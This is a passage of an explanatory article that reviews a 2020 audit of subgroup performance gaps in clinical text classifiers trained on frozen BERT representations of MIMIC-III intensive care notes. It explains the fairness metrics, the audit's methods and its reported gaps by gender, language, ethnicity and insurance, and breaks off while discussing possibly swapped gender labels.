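# Subgroup performance gaps in clinical prediction from pretrained text representations

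## What does it mean for a clinical text classifier to work worse for one group?

A clinical text classifier uses the notes that nurses and doctors write about a patient to estimate whether the patient has a certain condition or will have a certain outcome, such as death in hospital. A common way to build one is to train a small predictor on the output of a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned the patterns of language from a large body of text. The classifier can be right more often for some groups of patients than for others. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, trained classifiers for 57 prediction tasks on intensive care notes, compared their errors by gender, language, ethnicity and insurance, and found statistically significant differences along all four. Whether a classifier works worse for a group depends on which errors are counted, because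 it can do worse for that group on one measure and better on another.

### From a nursing note to a flag

On a patient's second day in intensive care, her nurse writes an end-of-shift summary, which might read: "Pt remains intubated. BP labile overnight, urine output down, family at bedside." A program splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and feeds them to the language model.

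Our example is BERT, a Google model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and adjusted the model's weights (its internal numbers) to better predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one passage really followed another. Neither task needs human labels, which is why the training text can be so large.

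After this pretraining, the model turns each token of a new text into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in BERT's smaller version. The numbers depend on the surrounding words, so "discharge" from a wound and "discharge" from hospital get different vectors. BERT also puts a special marker at the start of every text, and researchers commonly use its vector to represent the whole text. These vectors are called pretrained representations, or embeddings.

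To get a prediction from the representation, one can fine-tune BERT, which means continuing to adjust all of its weights on patients whose outcomes are known. Or one can freeze BERT, leaving its weights unchanged, and train only a small model, called the classifier head, on the vectors it outputs. Freezing saves a lot of computing because one can compute the vectors once and reuse them to train a head for each outcome. Zhang and colleagues also froze BERT because they wanted to examine its representations, which fine-tuning would have altered.

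Freezing the model may reduce its accuracy somewhat. When Devlin and colleagues compared the two approaches on finding names in text, the best frozen version scored 96.1 out of 100, nearly the same as the fine-tuned version's 96.4. But that test used the vectors of individual words. They warn in a footnote that the marker's vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until someone fine-tunes the model, because pretraining shaped it only for the exercise with pairs of passages. A head that relies on frozen marker vectors may therefore be much weaker than BERT's reputation suggests.

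The head can be a small neural network whose last step outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. Say our patient gets 0.34 for death in hospital. If the ward wants a yes or a no, somebody has to choose a threshold. She is flagged at a threshold of 0.30 but not at 0.40. Lowering the threshold catches more of the patients who will die but also raises more false alarms, so which cases a classifier misses depends on both the head and the threshold.

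### Whose notes they are

Zhang and colleagues took their notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records that researchers can use for free after completing a training course and signing an agreement. The records come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and cover 2001 to 2012. In *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) count 38,597 adult patients with 49,785 admissions, and 7,870 newborns. The adults' median age is 65.8, and 11.5% of their admissions end in death in the hospital. MIMIC's documentation lists 2,083,180 rows in the notes table, which includes nursing notes, discharge summaries and radiology reports. Names, addresses and other identifiers were removed before release.

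The group labels come from hospital administration and are less precise than the words "ethnicity" and "gender" suggest. MIMIC's *The patients table* defines gender as the patient's "genotypical sex", though the hospital probably did not run genetic tests on everyone. Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, raises the same doubt about the successor database, MIMIC-IV, and points out that its documentation does not specify whether the entry comes from an identity document, the patient or a clerk's guess. Language, ethnicity and insurance are recorded at each admission, so one patient can have different values on different visits. According to MIMIC's own documentation, this makes less sense for ethnicity than for marital status. The groups also differ greatly in size. In the largest set of records that Zhang and colleagues drew from MIMIC, 81.0% of patients were white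 and 84.3% spoke English.

In the United States, Medicare is the federal programme for people aged 65 and over, and for some younger people with long-term disabilities or kidney failure. Medicaid, which the federal government and the states fund jointly, covers people with low incomes. Private insurance mostly comes through an employer, so it mainly covers people of working age and their families. Comparing Medicare patients with privately insured patients therefore largely means comparing older people with younger ones, and a comparison that involves Medicaid also reflects the effects of poverty.

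### Measuring a classifier

A head gives each patient in a test set a score for some condition, and a threshold splits the patients into flagged and unflagged. A confusion matrix summarizes the result in four counts. True positives (TP) are flagged patients who have the condition, and false positives (FP) are flagged patients who do not. False negatives (FN) are unflagged patients who have the condition, and true negatives (TN) are unflagged patients who do not. For the diagnosis tasks on MIMIC-III, a patient counts as having the condition if the hospital's billing department entered a code for it after the stay.

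Recall is the share of true cases that get a flag, TP / (TP + FN). Specificity is the share of non-cases that get no flag, TN / (TN + FP). The flag rate is the share of all N patients who get a flag, (TP + FP) / N. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, TP / (TP + FP).

Two common summaries do without a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the average precision as the threshold comes down and recall climbs from 0 to 1. The two look rather unlike each other, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put them in nearly the same form:

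$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(\text{non-case}) \cdot \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

Here t ranges over the scores of the true cases, and FPR(t) is the share of non-cases that score above t. The only difference that depends on the model is that AUPRC divides FPR(t) by the share of all patients who score above t. That share is tiny near the top of the ranking, so false alarms there lower AUPRC heavily. Correcting a single mistake, in which a case is ranked just below a non-case, raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking but raises AUPRC more when the pair is closer to the top.

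This matters for comparing groups because the top of the ranking tends to fill with patients from the group where the condition is more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of patients were cases. At each step, they tried 15 small random shuffles of the scores and kept the best one. Choosing by AUPRC lowered the AUROC within the 1% group, while choosing by AUROC raised it in both groups. The evidence was weaker on four real datasets, one of them from MIMIC. Results were mixed where the groups had similar rates, and favoured the higher-rate group more clearly as the rates diverged. They recommend AUROC where missing a case is the more serious error. Two of them, Haoran Zhang and Matthew McDermott, had also worked on the 2020 audit, which prioritised missed cases but still chose among candidate heads by AUPRC.

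AUROC computed separately for each group can also miss a performance gap. If a head works equally well for men and women and we subtract 0.10 from every woman's score, the women's order doesn't change, so neither does their AUROC. But fewer women clear the shared threshold, and recall among them can only go down. For a related reason, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, warn against comparing groups by AUROC: the comparison leaves out how the cases of one group rank against the non-cases of the others.

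A calibration check would reveal the subtraction. A classifier is calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that 30 in 100 patients with a score of 0.30 have the condition. If the head was calibrated for women before the subtraction, about 40 in 100 women with a score of 0.30 would have the condition afterward.

### The three gaps

An audit of the kind Zhang and colleagues ran computes recall, specificity and flag rate separately for two groups, A and B, and subtracts:

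$$\text{recall gap} = \frac{TP_A}{\text{cases}_A} - \frac{TP_B}{\text{cases}_B}$$

$$\text{specificity gap} = \frac{TN_A}{\text{non-cases}_A} - \frac{TN_B}{\text{non-cases}_B}$$

$$\text{parity gap} = \frac{\text{flagged}_A}{N_A} - \frac{\text{flagged}_B}{N_B}$$

Each group has TP + FN cases, TN + FP non-cases and TP + FP flagged patients. Each gap corresponds to a fairness criterion in machine learning. Demographic parity means a parity gap of zero. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named a recall gap of zero "equal opportunity" and used "equalized odds" for the stricter case where the specificity gap is also zero.

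The gaps can conflict. In an invented example, groups A and B have 100 patients each, and the condition is twice as common in A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 20 | 10 |
| Flagged cases (TP) | 16 | 6 |
| Missed cases (FN) | 4 | 4 |
| False alarms (FP) | 16 | 9 |
| Correctly unflagged (TN) | 64 | 81 |
| Recall | 16/20 = 0.80 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Specificity | 64/80 = 0.80 | 81/90 = 0.90 |
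| Flag rate | 32/100 = 0.32 | 15/100 = 0.15 |

Subtracting group B's rates from group A's gives a recall gap of +0.20, a specificity gap of −0.10 and a parity gap of +0.17. The classifier works better for sick patients in group A, where it catches four cases in five, and for healthy patients in group B, where false alarms are half as frequent. Overall accuracy does not show this difference, because 87 of 100 decisions are right in group B and only 80 in group A, even though the classifier misses a larger share of sick patients in B. The number of missed cases does not show the recall gap either, since it is 4 in both groups.

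These gaps cause different harms. A recall gap means that sick patients in one group more often miss the follow-up a flag would have prompted, such as a second look by a senior doctor or an earlier test. A specificity gap means that healthy patients in one group more often go through unnecessary tests and worry. A parity gap is a difference in how often groups are flagged, whether or not the flags are correct. Whether a higher flag rate is an advantage depends on what follows from a flag. Patients may want a flag that brings a bed with closer monitoring, but may not want one that prompts an early conversation about stopping treatment. Saying that a parity gap "favours" the group with more flags is therefore only a convention.

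Zhang and colleagues put the recall gap first for two reasons. First, they expect hospitals to use such models mostly as diagnostic aids, where a missed case is worse than a false alarm. That is sensible for most of their tasks, though it depends on what the flag is for. Second, they say cases are the minority in all their tasks, so a useless classifier that never flags anyone would have perfect specificity and no specificity gap. This reason is weaker, because the same classifier would have zero recall in every group and so no recall gap either. Its recall level would show that it is useless, which is a reason to report levels alongside gaps rather than to prefer one gap over another. Cases are also not always the minority, since 92.7% of patients in the largest set of records count as positive for the task "any disease".

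### Why equal flag rates are a doubtful aim

The flag rate mixes a classifier's errors with how common the condition is:

flag rate = recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

The base rate is the share of the group that has the condition. If group B in the example had the same recall and specificity as group A, 0.80 each, its flag rate would be 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.26, while group A's would still be 0.32. The classifier would then have the same error rates in both groups, but a parity gap of 0.06 would remain because their base rates differ. A perfect classifier would have a larger gap, 0.10, because it would flag exactly the 20 cases in A and the 10 in B. Closing that gap would require flagging ten healthy people in B, missing ten sick people in A, or some mixture of the two.

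Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it rules out the ideal predictor whenever the outcome is more common in one group, and because it guarantees very little. A classifier could pick out the right patients in one group and pick at random in the other, and it would pass as long as it picked the same percentage of each. They add that this can happen without any ill intent when there is little training data for one of the groups. Some patient groups in MIMIC-III are small.

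Base rates in intensive care differ between groups. In the largest set of records from the 2020 audit, 38.0% of men and 25.8% of women had a code for coronary atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the heart's arteries. (The audit's appendix swaps these two figures, but only this assignment is consistent with the overall rate of 32.7%.) A classifier that reproduced the codes perfectly would therefore show a parity gap of 12 percentage points between men and women. Zhang and colleagues kept the parity gap for comparison with fields where equal selection rates matter more, but said that it may be a problematic measure in healthcare. It is most useful when a flag allocates something scarce and one wants to know who receives it. Without the base rates, it is weak evidence that a classifier makes worse predictions for one group.

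## How was the 57-task audit carried out?

Zhang and colleagues first trained a language model further on the notes in MIMIC-III. They then froze it and trained 57 classifier heads on its output, one for each outcome. They compared each head's errors across patient groups and counted the tasks with a statistically significant gap. Those counts are the audit's main result, and they depend on several decisions that another team could reasonably have made differently.

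### Pretraining on the hospital's notes

Zhang and colleagues started from SciBERT, a version of BERT that other researchers had pretrained on scientific text. Clinical versions of BERT trained on MIMIC notes already existed, but the team made its own because SciBERT had outperformed another starting model on several tasks and because they wanted to prepare the text differently.

MIMIC's notes have bracketed placeholders in place of names and dates, so an appointment may be dated 2126. Earlier clinical models either kept these placeholders unchanged or dropped them. Zhang and colleagues instead replaced each one with a token for its type, so every date became the same token.

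The other change was whole-word masking, which hides all the pieces of a word together. If the tokenizer splits "intubated" into "intub" and "ated" and training hides only "ated", the model can predict it from "intub" without using the rest of the sentence. Hiding both pieces makes the prediction harder and the context more useful.

Training then took one pass through about 8 million short passages (up to 128 tokens) and one through about 4 million longer ones (up to 512). Zhang and colleagues left out outpatient notes, which they could not link to details such as insurance, but otherwise describe using all the notes in the database. That probably includes notes from the patients they later used to test the heads. To predict hospital readmission in *ClinicalBERT*, Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2019) instead split the admissions into five parts, pretrained on four and tested on the fifth,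 to keep the test results independent of the training. The overlap in the audit involves only text, not outcome labels. It may make all the heads look somewhat better than they would on new patients, and its effect on the gaps is hard to guess.

### From a stack of notes to one probability

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, and the notes on one intensive care patient can be many times longer, so Zhang and colleagues cut the notes into pieces that fit. For tasks that used many notes, they started with the latest and worked backward until they had 30 pieces or ran out of notes, because they considered later notes more informative.

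The researchers ran each piece through the frozen model separately. They represented it by taking the start marker's vector from each of the last four layers and joining the four end to end, which gives 4 × 768 = 3,072 numbers. They chose this method because it had done best among the frozen options in the name-finding test by Devlin and colleagues. That test used the vectors of individual words, so it is weak evidence for what works best with start markers.

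Besides the 3,072 numbers from the text, Zhang and colleagues gave the heads the patient's age and three standard scores of how ill an intensive care patient is: OASIS, SAPS II and SOFA. They reasoned that very acute conditions often leave doctors fewer treatment options, and that a strong classifier should account for this. That makes sense for building a realistic classifier, but it complicates an audit of the language model because severity scores can predict death without any notes. Age also largely separates Medicare patients from privately insured ones, so a gap between those two groups could come from how a head uses age, even if the text vectors worked equally well for both.

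A head that takes only those four numbers as input would have been a useful control. If it showed the same gaps, the text could hardly be the main cause. The code Zhang and colleagues released queues 114 training runs, 57 tasks for each of two pretrained models (the main one and a version trained to carry less information about gender), and all of them use the text.

During training, every piece carries the label of the whole record. If a patient had pneumonia, a piece that only describes a family visit counts as an example of pneumonia too. The head then outputs one probability per piece, and a formula from Huang and colleagues merges them:

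$$P = \frac{P_{\max} + P_{\text{mean}} \cdot n/c}{1 + n/c}$$

Here n is the number of pieces, P_max and P_mean are the highest and the average probability among them, and c is a constant. Suppose a patient has four pieces with probabilities 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.80. The maximum is 0.80 and the mean is 0.30. With c = 2, n/c is 2, so

$$P = \frac{0.80 + 0.30 \times 2}{1 + 2} = \frac{1.40}{3} \approx 0.47$$

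The result is a weighted average, with weight c/(n + c) on the maximum and n/(n + c) on the mean. Huang and colleagues included the maximum because many pieces contain nothing relevant, and one relevant piece should be able to raise the score. They included the mean because a single high value may be noise. With more pieces, it is more likely that one is high by chance, so the weight on the mean grows with n.

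The length of the record therefore affects the score. A patient with 30 pieces and the same maximum and mean as above would get 0.33 instead of 0.47, and a threshold of 0.40 would separate the two. If one group tends to have longer records, perhaps because its members stay longer, the merging step alone could contribute to a gap. The constant c controls the strength of this effect. Huang and colleagues chose c = 2, while Zhang and colleagues tuned it separately for each task.

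### The 57 tasks

The audit took its patients and most of its labels from a public set of prediction problems that Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues built from MIMIC-III in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (2017). They excluded patients under 18 and any hospital admission with more than one intensive care stay or a transfer between units. They also set aside 15% of patients as a fixed test set, which the audit reused. Zhang and colleagues used 20% of the remaining patients as validation data, for choices such as the threshold, and trained on the rest.

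One task is to predict death in hospital using nursing and physician notes from the first 48 hours. The other 56 are diagnosis tasks. Harutyunyan and colleagues had grouped billing codes into 25 conditions: 12 acute ones such as shock, 8 chronic ones such as chronic kidney disease, and 5 that can be either. Zhang and colleagues added "any acute", "any chronic" and "any disease", then ran each of the resulting 28 tasks twice, once with all the notes and once with only the first note.

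| Tasks | Text | Records | Base rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Nursing and physician notes, first 48 hours | 15,892 | 13.2% | 0.87 |
| 25 single diagnoses, all notes | Nursing and physician notes plus discharge summaries | 30,598 | 3.7% to 41.1% | 0.65 to 0.94 |
| 25 single diagnoses, first note | One early nursing or physician note | 16,689 | 2.5% to 42.2% | 0.56 to 0.84 |

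The three combined tasks have much higher base rates. With all notes, about 79% of patients count as positive for "any acute" and for "any chronic", and 93% for "any disease".

The all-notes version is closer to extracting a diagnosis than to forecasting one. A discharge summary usually names the patient's main diagnoses, and Huang and colleagues point out that doctors may write it after the patient has left. The billing codes also date from after the stay, so the task for the head is largely to identify in the text the diagnoses that the billing department entered separately. Harutyunyan and colleagues call their version of the task "retrospective" because the codes have no timestamps and so don't show when a patient fell ill or was diagnosed.

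Even so, the heads were not especially good at extraction. For diabetes without complications, the all-notes head reached an AUROC of 0.67, although the word "diabetes" should appear in many of the summaries. The best network in the original benchmark reached 0.80 on the same diagnosis using physiological measurements and no notes. For chronic kidney disease, the audit's head did better, scoring 0.86 against the benchmark's 0.77. The two sets of patients overlap but are not identical, so small differences mean little. I wouldn't draw a conclusion from the diabetes result alone, but together with Devlin and colleagues' warning about start markers, it suggests that the frozen vectors lose much of what the notes contain.

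The first-note version is closer to forecasting. If a patient develops pneumonia on the sixth day, it cannot appear in a note from the first two days, yet the patient still counts as a case. For chronic conditions the task is still extraction, because an admitting nurse may well write down that a patient has kidney disease. AUROC is lower with less text, falling from 0.82 to 0.71 for pneumonia and from 0.90 to 0.82 for respiratory failure. The patients also differ between versions, because Zhang and colleagues dropped everyone without a suitable early note. The base rate of respiratory failure is 17.5% in the all-notes set and 8.3% in the first-note set. A gap that appears in only one version could therefore be due to the difference in notes or in patients.

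The 57 tasks also provide far less evidence than 57 independent tasks would, because most conditions appear twice, the combined tasks reuse the labels of the single ones, and many of the same patients appear throughout.

### Choosing a head and a threshold

For each task, Zhang and colleagues tried a grid of small neural networks. The networks differed in their number of layers, how quickly the layers narrowed, and dropout (the share of units switched off at random during training to prevent memorisation). They kept the network with the highest AUPRC on the validation patients.

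McDermott and colleagues later showed that choosing by AUPRC can favour the group with the higher base rate. Base rates for men and women in the audit rarely differ much, so any such bias between them is probably small. It could be larger between insurance types for chronic diseases, because patients' ages differ by insurance type.

To turn scores into flags, Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score on the validation data and applied it to all groups. F1 combines precision and recall:

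$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The denominator of F1 is the number of flagged patients plus the number of true cases. Flagging one more patient whose risk is p adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if 2p exceeds the current F1. The best threshold for a calibrated classifier is therefore half the best F1 it can reach, which is 0.40 for a task with a best F1 of 0.80 and 0.10 for a task with a best F1 of 0.20.

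A threshold of 0.10 implicitly treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm, while a threshold of 0.40 treats it as one and a half times as bad. The F1 rule therefore sets this trade-off by how predictable a condition is, regardless of how dangerous it is to miss. This fits poorly with the audit's argument for putting recall first, which was about clinical harm.

The rule also leaves little room for a recall gap in some tasks. In the "any disease" task, 93% of patients are cases, so flagging everyone already gives an F1 of about 0.96. A classifier needs a recall of at least 0.93 to match that.

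Other thresholds are easy to justify. CSC2541's *Homework 2* (2020), a course assignment in which students run a very similar audit on MIMIC-III, sets the threshold at 0.3 for predicting death in intensive care. Moving the threshold changes recall and specificity in every group, usually by different amounts, so it can create or remove a significant gap without retraining the model.

### Deciding which gaps count

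Gender has two recorded values, and Zhang and colleagues reduced language to English and other. They compared five ethnic groups (white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and "other") and three insurance groups (Medicare, Medicaid and private). They dropped patients of unknown language or ethnicity from those comparisons, and left out the small self-pay and government insurance groups.

With more than two groups, they used the largest-difference rule. If m is the recall, specificity or flag rate, the gap for group j is

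$$\text{gap}_j = m_j - m_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i |m_j - m_i|$$

Each group's gap is the difference between it and the group that differs from it most. Zhang and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of caution. Their results table labels the rows "White vs. Other" and so on, which is easy to misread as comparing white patients with all other patients combined.

Suppose a head's recall is 0.75 for Asian patients, 0.70 for white, 0.64 for Black, 0.60 for "other" and 0.55 for Hispanic patients. The gap is +0.15 for white patients, measured against Hispanic patients, and −0.11 for Black patients, measured against Asian patients. Asian and Hispanic patients get +0.20 and −0.20, so the same difference appears in two rows.

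A small group can therefore determine the gaps of larger ones. Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, reused the audit's preprocessing code, and only 49 of their 2,591 test patients for the death task were Asian. At the overall death rate, six or seven of them would have died, so one more missed death lowers recall by about 15 percentage points. In the example, that would take Asian recall from 0.75 to about 0.60. The gap for Black patients would then go from −0.11 to +0.09, even though the predictions for Black patients had not changed.

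Zhang and colleagues used the bootstrap to judge whether a gap was significant. They drew 1,000 random resamples of the test set, recomputed the gap in each, and formed a 95% interval. A gap counts as significant if the interval excludes zero. In the usual method, which Harutyunyan and colleagues used for their benchmark, each resample has as many patients as the test set, with repeats allowed, and the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results.

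The paper does not specify how the bootstrap treats the largest-difference rule. If the comparison group stays fixed across resamples, the interval does not account for that group having been chosen because it was furthest away, and too many gaps will pass. If the comparison group is chosen again in each resample, the gap for a group in the middle can switch between positive and negative, which widens its interval to include zero.

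Either way, the interval covers only chance variation in which patients are in the test set, because the head stays the same in all 1,000 resamples. Retraining it with another random seed would give a somewhat different head, and Amir and colleagues found that changing the seed alone can shift performance for particular groups while overall performance hardly changes.

The last step was to count the gaps that passed the test and record which group each one favoured. Ten rows of groups (one for gender, one for language, five for ethnicity and three for insurance), three kinds of gap and 57 tasks make 1,710 comparisons. The counts do not include the size of each gap. A three-point gap between men and women may count while a fifteen-point gap for Hispanic patients does not, because there are more men and women to measure.

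With so many comparisons, some will appear significant by chance, so an appendix reports results corrected with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and, with 57 tests and a limit of 5%, compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/57. It accepts every result up to the last one that is at or below its threshold. No result with a p-value above 0.05 can be accepted, so the correction should only remove findings. Yet after correction, the number of significant recall gaps for Medicare patients rises from 33 to 35, and the number of significant specificity gaps for privately insured patients rises from 40 to 44. The corrected and uncorrected counts must therefore come from different tests, resamples or error limits.

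An undated poster of the same audit by Zhang and colleagues also reports different counts. It lists 25 significant recall gaps for Medicare patients, compared with 33 in the paper, and 22 significant specificity gaps for Asian patients, compared with 8 in the paper. The data may have changed as well as the analysis, since the poster reports 88.5% English speakers, while the paper reports 83.3% for its death task and 84.3% for its all-notes tasks.

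## What gaps did the 57-task audit report?

Zhang and colleagues found significant gaps along all four attributes, but more than half of them concern insurance. Recall differed significantly between men and women on 13 of the 57 tasks, and between English speakers and other patients on 7. It differed significantly on 33 tasks between Medicare patients and whichever insurance group differed from them most. According to the abstract, the gaps often favour the majority group, which fits the recall of Medicare patients well but most of the other results poorly.

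### The main table

The counts below are from before any correction for multiple testing. An entry of "28 of 33" means that 33 tasks had a significant gap and the group in that row did better on 28 of them. The paper reports the total and the percentage, and the first number is calculated from those. In the parity column, "better" only means flagged more often.

| Group | Recall gaps | Parity gaps | Specificity gaps |
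|---|---|---|---|
| Men (against women) | 8 of 13 (62%) | 9 of 25 (36%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| English speakers (against all others) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| White | 3 of 4 (75%) | 18 of 22 (82%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Black | 1 of 5 (20%) | 13 of 18 (72%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Hispanic | 0 of 7 (0%) | 0 of 18 (0%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Asian | 5 of 8 (62%) | 7 of 7 (100%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
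| "Other" ethnicity | 0 of 10 (0%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Medicare | 28 of 33 (85%) | 47 of 51 (92%) | 3 of 48 (6%) |
| Private insurance | 1 of 15 (7%) | 1 of 41 (2%) | 39 of 40 (98%) |
| Medicaid | 4 of 20 (20%) | 6 of 31 (19%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

The ethnicity and insurance rows use the largest-difference rule, so the comparison group can change from task to task.

Of the 1,710 comparisons, 567 are significant: 122 for recall, 238 for parity and 207 for specificity. Recall has the fewest partly because it is calculated only from true cases, which are a minority in most tasks. A recall gap therefore usually has to be larger than a specificity gap to reach significance. The lower count doesn't mean that the heads had smaller subgroup gaps in missed cases than in false alarms.

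The parity column has the most results but is the least informative about errors. In the CSC2541 assignment, students had to explain why the parity gap is "almost never a useful metric" in healthcare. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who co-wrote the audit, taught the course, and Haoran Zhang was a teaching assistant, according to the course page, University of Toronto's *CSC2541HS* (2020).

### Insurance

The three insurance rows contain 309 of the 567 significant results but only 30% of the comparisons. Three in five insurance comparisons are significant, compared with about one in five of the rest.

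Among tasks with a significant gap, Medicare patients had higher recall on 28 of 33 and lower specificity on 45 of 48. The heads were more likely to detect a condition in Medicare patients who had it, and more likely to falsely flag it in those who didn't. In the same comparison, privately insured patients had lower recall on 14 of 15 tasks and higher specificity on 39 of 40. Their lower recall is not what we would expect if the heads mainly failed poorer patients, since private insurance usually signals a better social position than Medicaid. Medicare patients are mostly over 65, and age may account for much of the difference.

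The 309 results overstate the number of separate findings, because the largest-difference rule can count one difference twice. This seems to have happened often for recall. Medicare patients had significantly lower recall on five tasks, and there were also five significant gaps in favour of the other two groups, one for private insurance and four for Medicaid. In the other direction, 28 gaps favoured Medicare, and 30 went against private insurance or Medicaid.

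Gender and language have one row each, so their counts contain no such repeats. A fairer comparison uses the largest single recall count for each attribute. Insurance still leads, with 33 tasks, compared with 13 for gender, 10 for ethnicity and 7 for language.

### Ethnicity

Hispanic patients had significantly lower recall than their comparison group on 7 tasks and significantly higher recall on none. They had higher specificity on all 20 tasks with a significant specificity gap, and the heads flagged them less often on all 18 tasks with a parity gap. The results for patients of "other" ethnicity were just as one-sided, and this group had the most recall gaps of the five, all unfavourable. Zhang and colleagues attribute the "other" category to poor labelling and describe it as very mixed, so it is hard to know which patients the result concerns.

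The audit found a significant recall gap between White patients and the group whose recall differed most from theirs on 4 of the 57 tasks. White patients had the higher recall on 3 of those 4, but four tasks are very little evidence. Asian patients had the higher recall on 5 of the 8 tasks where they had a recall gap, and the models flagged them more often on all 7 tasks where they had a parity gap.

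The results for Black patients are the most worrying in the table, although the counts are small. These patients had lower recall on 4 of the 5 tasks with a recall gap and lower specificity on 9 of the 11 with a specificity gap, while the heads flagged them more often on 13 of 18 tasks. Flagging more patients normally means missing fewer cases, but the extra flags here seem to have gone largely to patients without the condition. The table isn't enough to confirm this, because the recall and specificity gaps may be on different tasks and may involve different comparison groups.

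Zhang and colleagues suggest that recall may be lower for Black and Hispanic patients because they use the healthcare system less. Lower use could leave less information in their records, but the team did not test this explanation, and they say they did not try to separate the possible sources of the gaps.

### Gender and language

For language, 5 of the 7 significant recall gaps favour patients who do not speak English. The heads also flagged these patients more often on 15 of 17 tasks and raised more false alarms among them on 8 of 9. This is surprising, since notes about a patient who needs an interpreter might be expected to contain less information. The audit combined all languages other than English, so we can't tell whether that is true for any particular language.

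The table lists 13 gender gaps in recall, 8 of which favor men, and 20 in specificity, 16 of which favor men. Zhang and colleagues write in their discussion that men tend to have higher recall "for most tasks", but 8 is a majority only of the 13 tasks with a significant difference in recall, and the other 44 tasks showed no significant difference. The 8 to 5 split is also close to even. A fair coin gives at least 8 heads in 13 tosses about 29% of the time, and the tasks amount to fewer than 13 independent tosses because they share patients and diagnoses.

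### Do the gaps favour the majority?

The majority groups are men, English speakers, white patients and Medicare patients. Their four rows contain 57 significant recall gaps in total (the match with the number of tasks is a coincidence), of which 41, or 72%, favour the majority. This is weaker support for the claim in the abstract than it appears, because 28 of the 41 come from Medicare. For gender, language and ethnicity together, the majority group was ahead on 13 of 24, or 54%.

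The abstract lists language among the attributes where the majority often does better. Zhang and colleagues correctly make an exception for language in the results section, but they leave that exception out of the abstract and their poster. Someone who read only the abstract would get the direction of the language result backwards.

For specificity, by contrast, the majority groups did better in only 29 of 89 significant gaps, again mostly because of Medicare. Excluding insurance comparisons, they did better in 26 of 41. Whether the heads favoured the majority depends heavily on whether one measures recall or specificity, and on whether one includes insurance. Medicare patients make up 55.6% of the all-notes records because intensive care patients tend to be old, so their advantage in recall is poor evidence that a classifier serves socially dominant groups better.

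A more accurate summary would have been that the heads had lower recall for Hispanic patients, patients of "other" ethnicity and people not on Medicare.

### Low recall, high specificity

In most rows, the group had higher recall and lower specificity, or the reverse. This is clearest for English speakers, Hispanic patients, patients of "other" ethnicity, the privately insured and Medicaid patients. Together, these five groups had higher recall in only 7 of 59 significant recall gaps, but higher specificity in 101 of 108 significant specificity gaps. They also got fewer flags in 106 of 115 parity gaps. White and Medicare patients got more flags and had mostly higher recall and mostly lower specificity.

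Three rows don't fit the pattern. Results were better for men and worse for Black patients on both measures, while the specificity gap for Asian patients had no overall direction.

For seven of the ten groups, then, it would be misleading to say simply that the heads worked better or worse. The heads may have been more likely to miss pneumonia in Hispanic patients who had it, but less likely to flag it in those who didn't. Hispanic patients are at a disadvantage on recall, the measure Zhang and colleagues rank first, but a hospital that mainly wanted to avoid false alarms would read the same row as favorable to them.

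The poster is a limited check on how stable these patterns are. It comes from the same team and uses the same database, so it isn't a replication, but its counts differ enough to show which results hold when the data or the analysis changes. It has no counts for gender or language. Each entry is again the number of significant gaps that favour the group.

| Group | Recall, paper | Recall, poster | Specificity, paper | Specificity, poster |
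|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 12 | 3 of 8 |
| Black | 1 of 5 | 1 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Hispanic | 0 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 20 of 20 | 21 of 21 |
| Asian | 5 of 8 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 21 of 22 |
| "Other" ethnicity | 0 of 10 | 2 of 17 | 9 of 9 | 17 of 17 |
| Medicare | 28 of 33 | 20 of 25 | 3 of 48 | 1 of 32 |
| Private insurance | 1 of 15 | 2 of 13 | 39 of 40 | 24 of 25 |
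| Medicaid | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 25 of 30 | 21 of 23 |

The results for Hispanic patients, patients of "other" ethnicity and all three insurance groups largely persist in the poster. Recall is still lower for Black patients, on 10 tasks instead of 4, but their lower specificity mostly disappears. Recall for Asian patients, which had appeared higher, is lower in the poster.

### Are the men and women labelled correctly?

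Swapping the group labels would reverse the direction of the gender gaps but wouldn't change their number. Two oddities in the published tables make that direction uncertain.

One is in the appendix table of base rates, which lists coronary atherosclerosis in 25.80% of men and 38.03% of women. The same table gives an overall rate of 32.66% and a male share of 56.07%. As printed, these figures are inconsistent:

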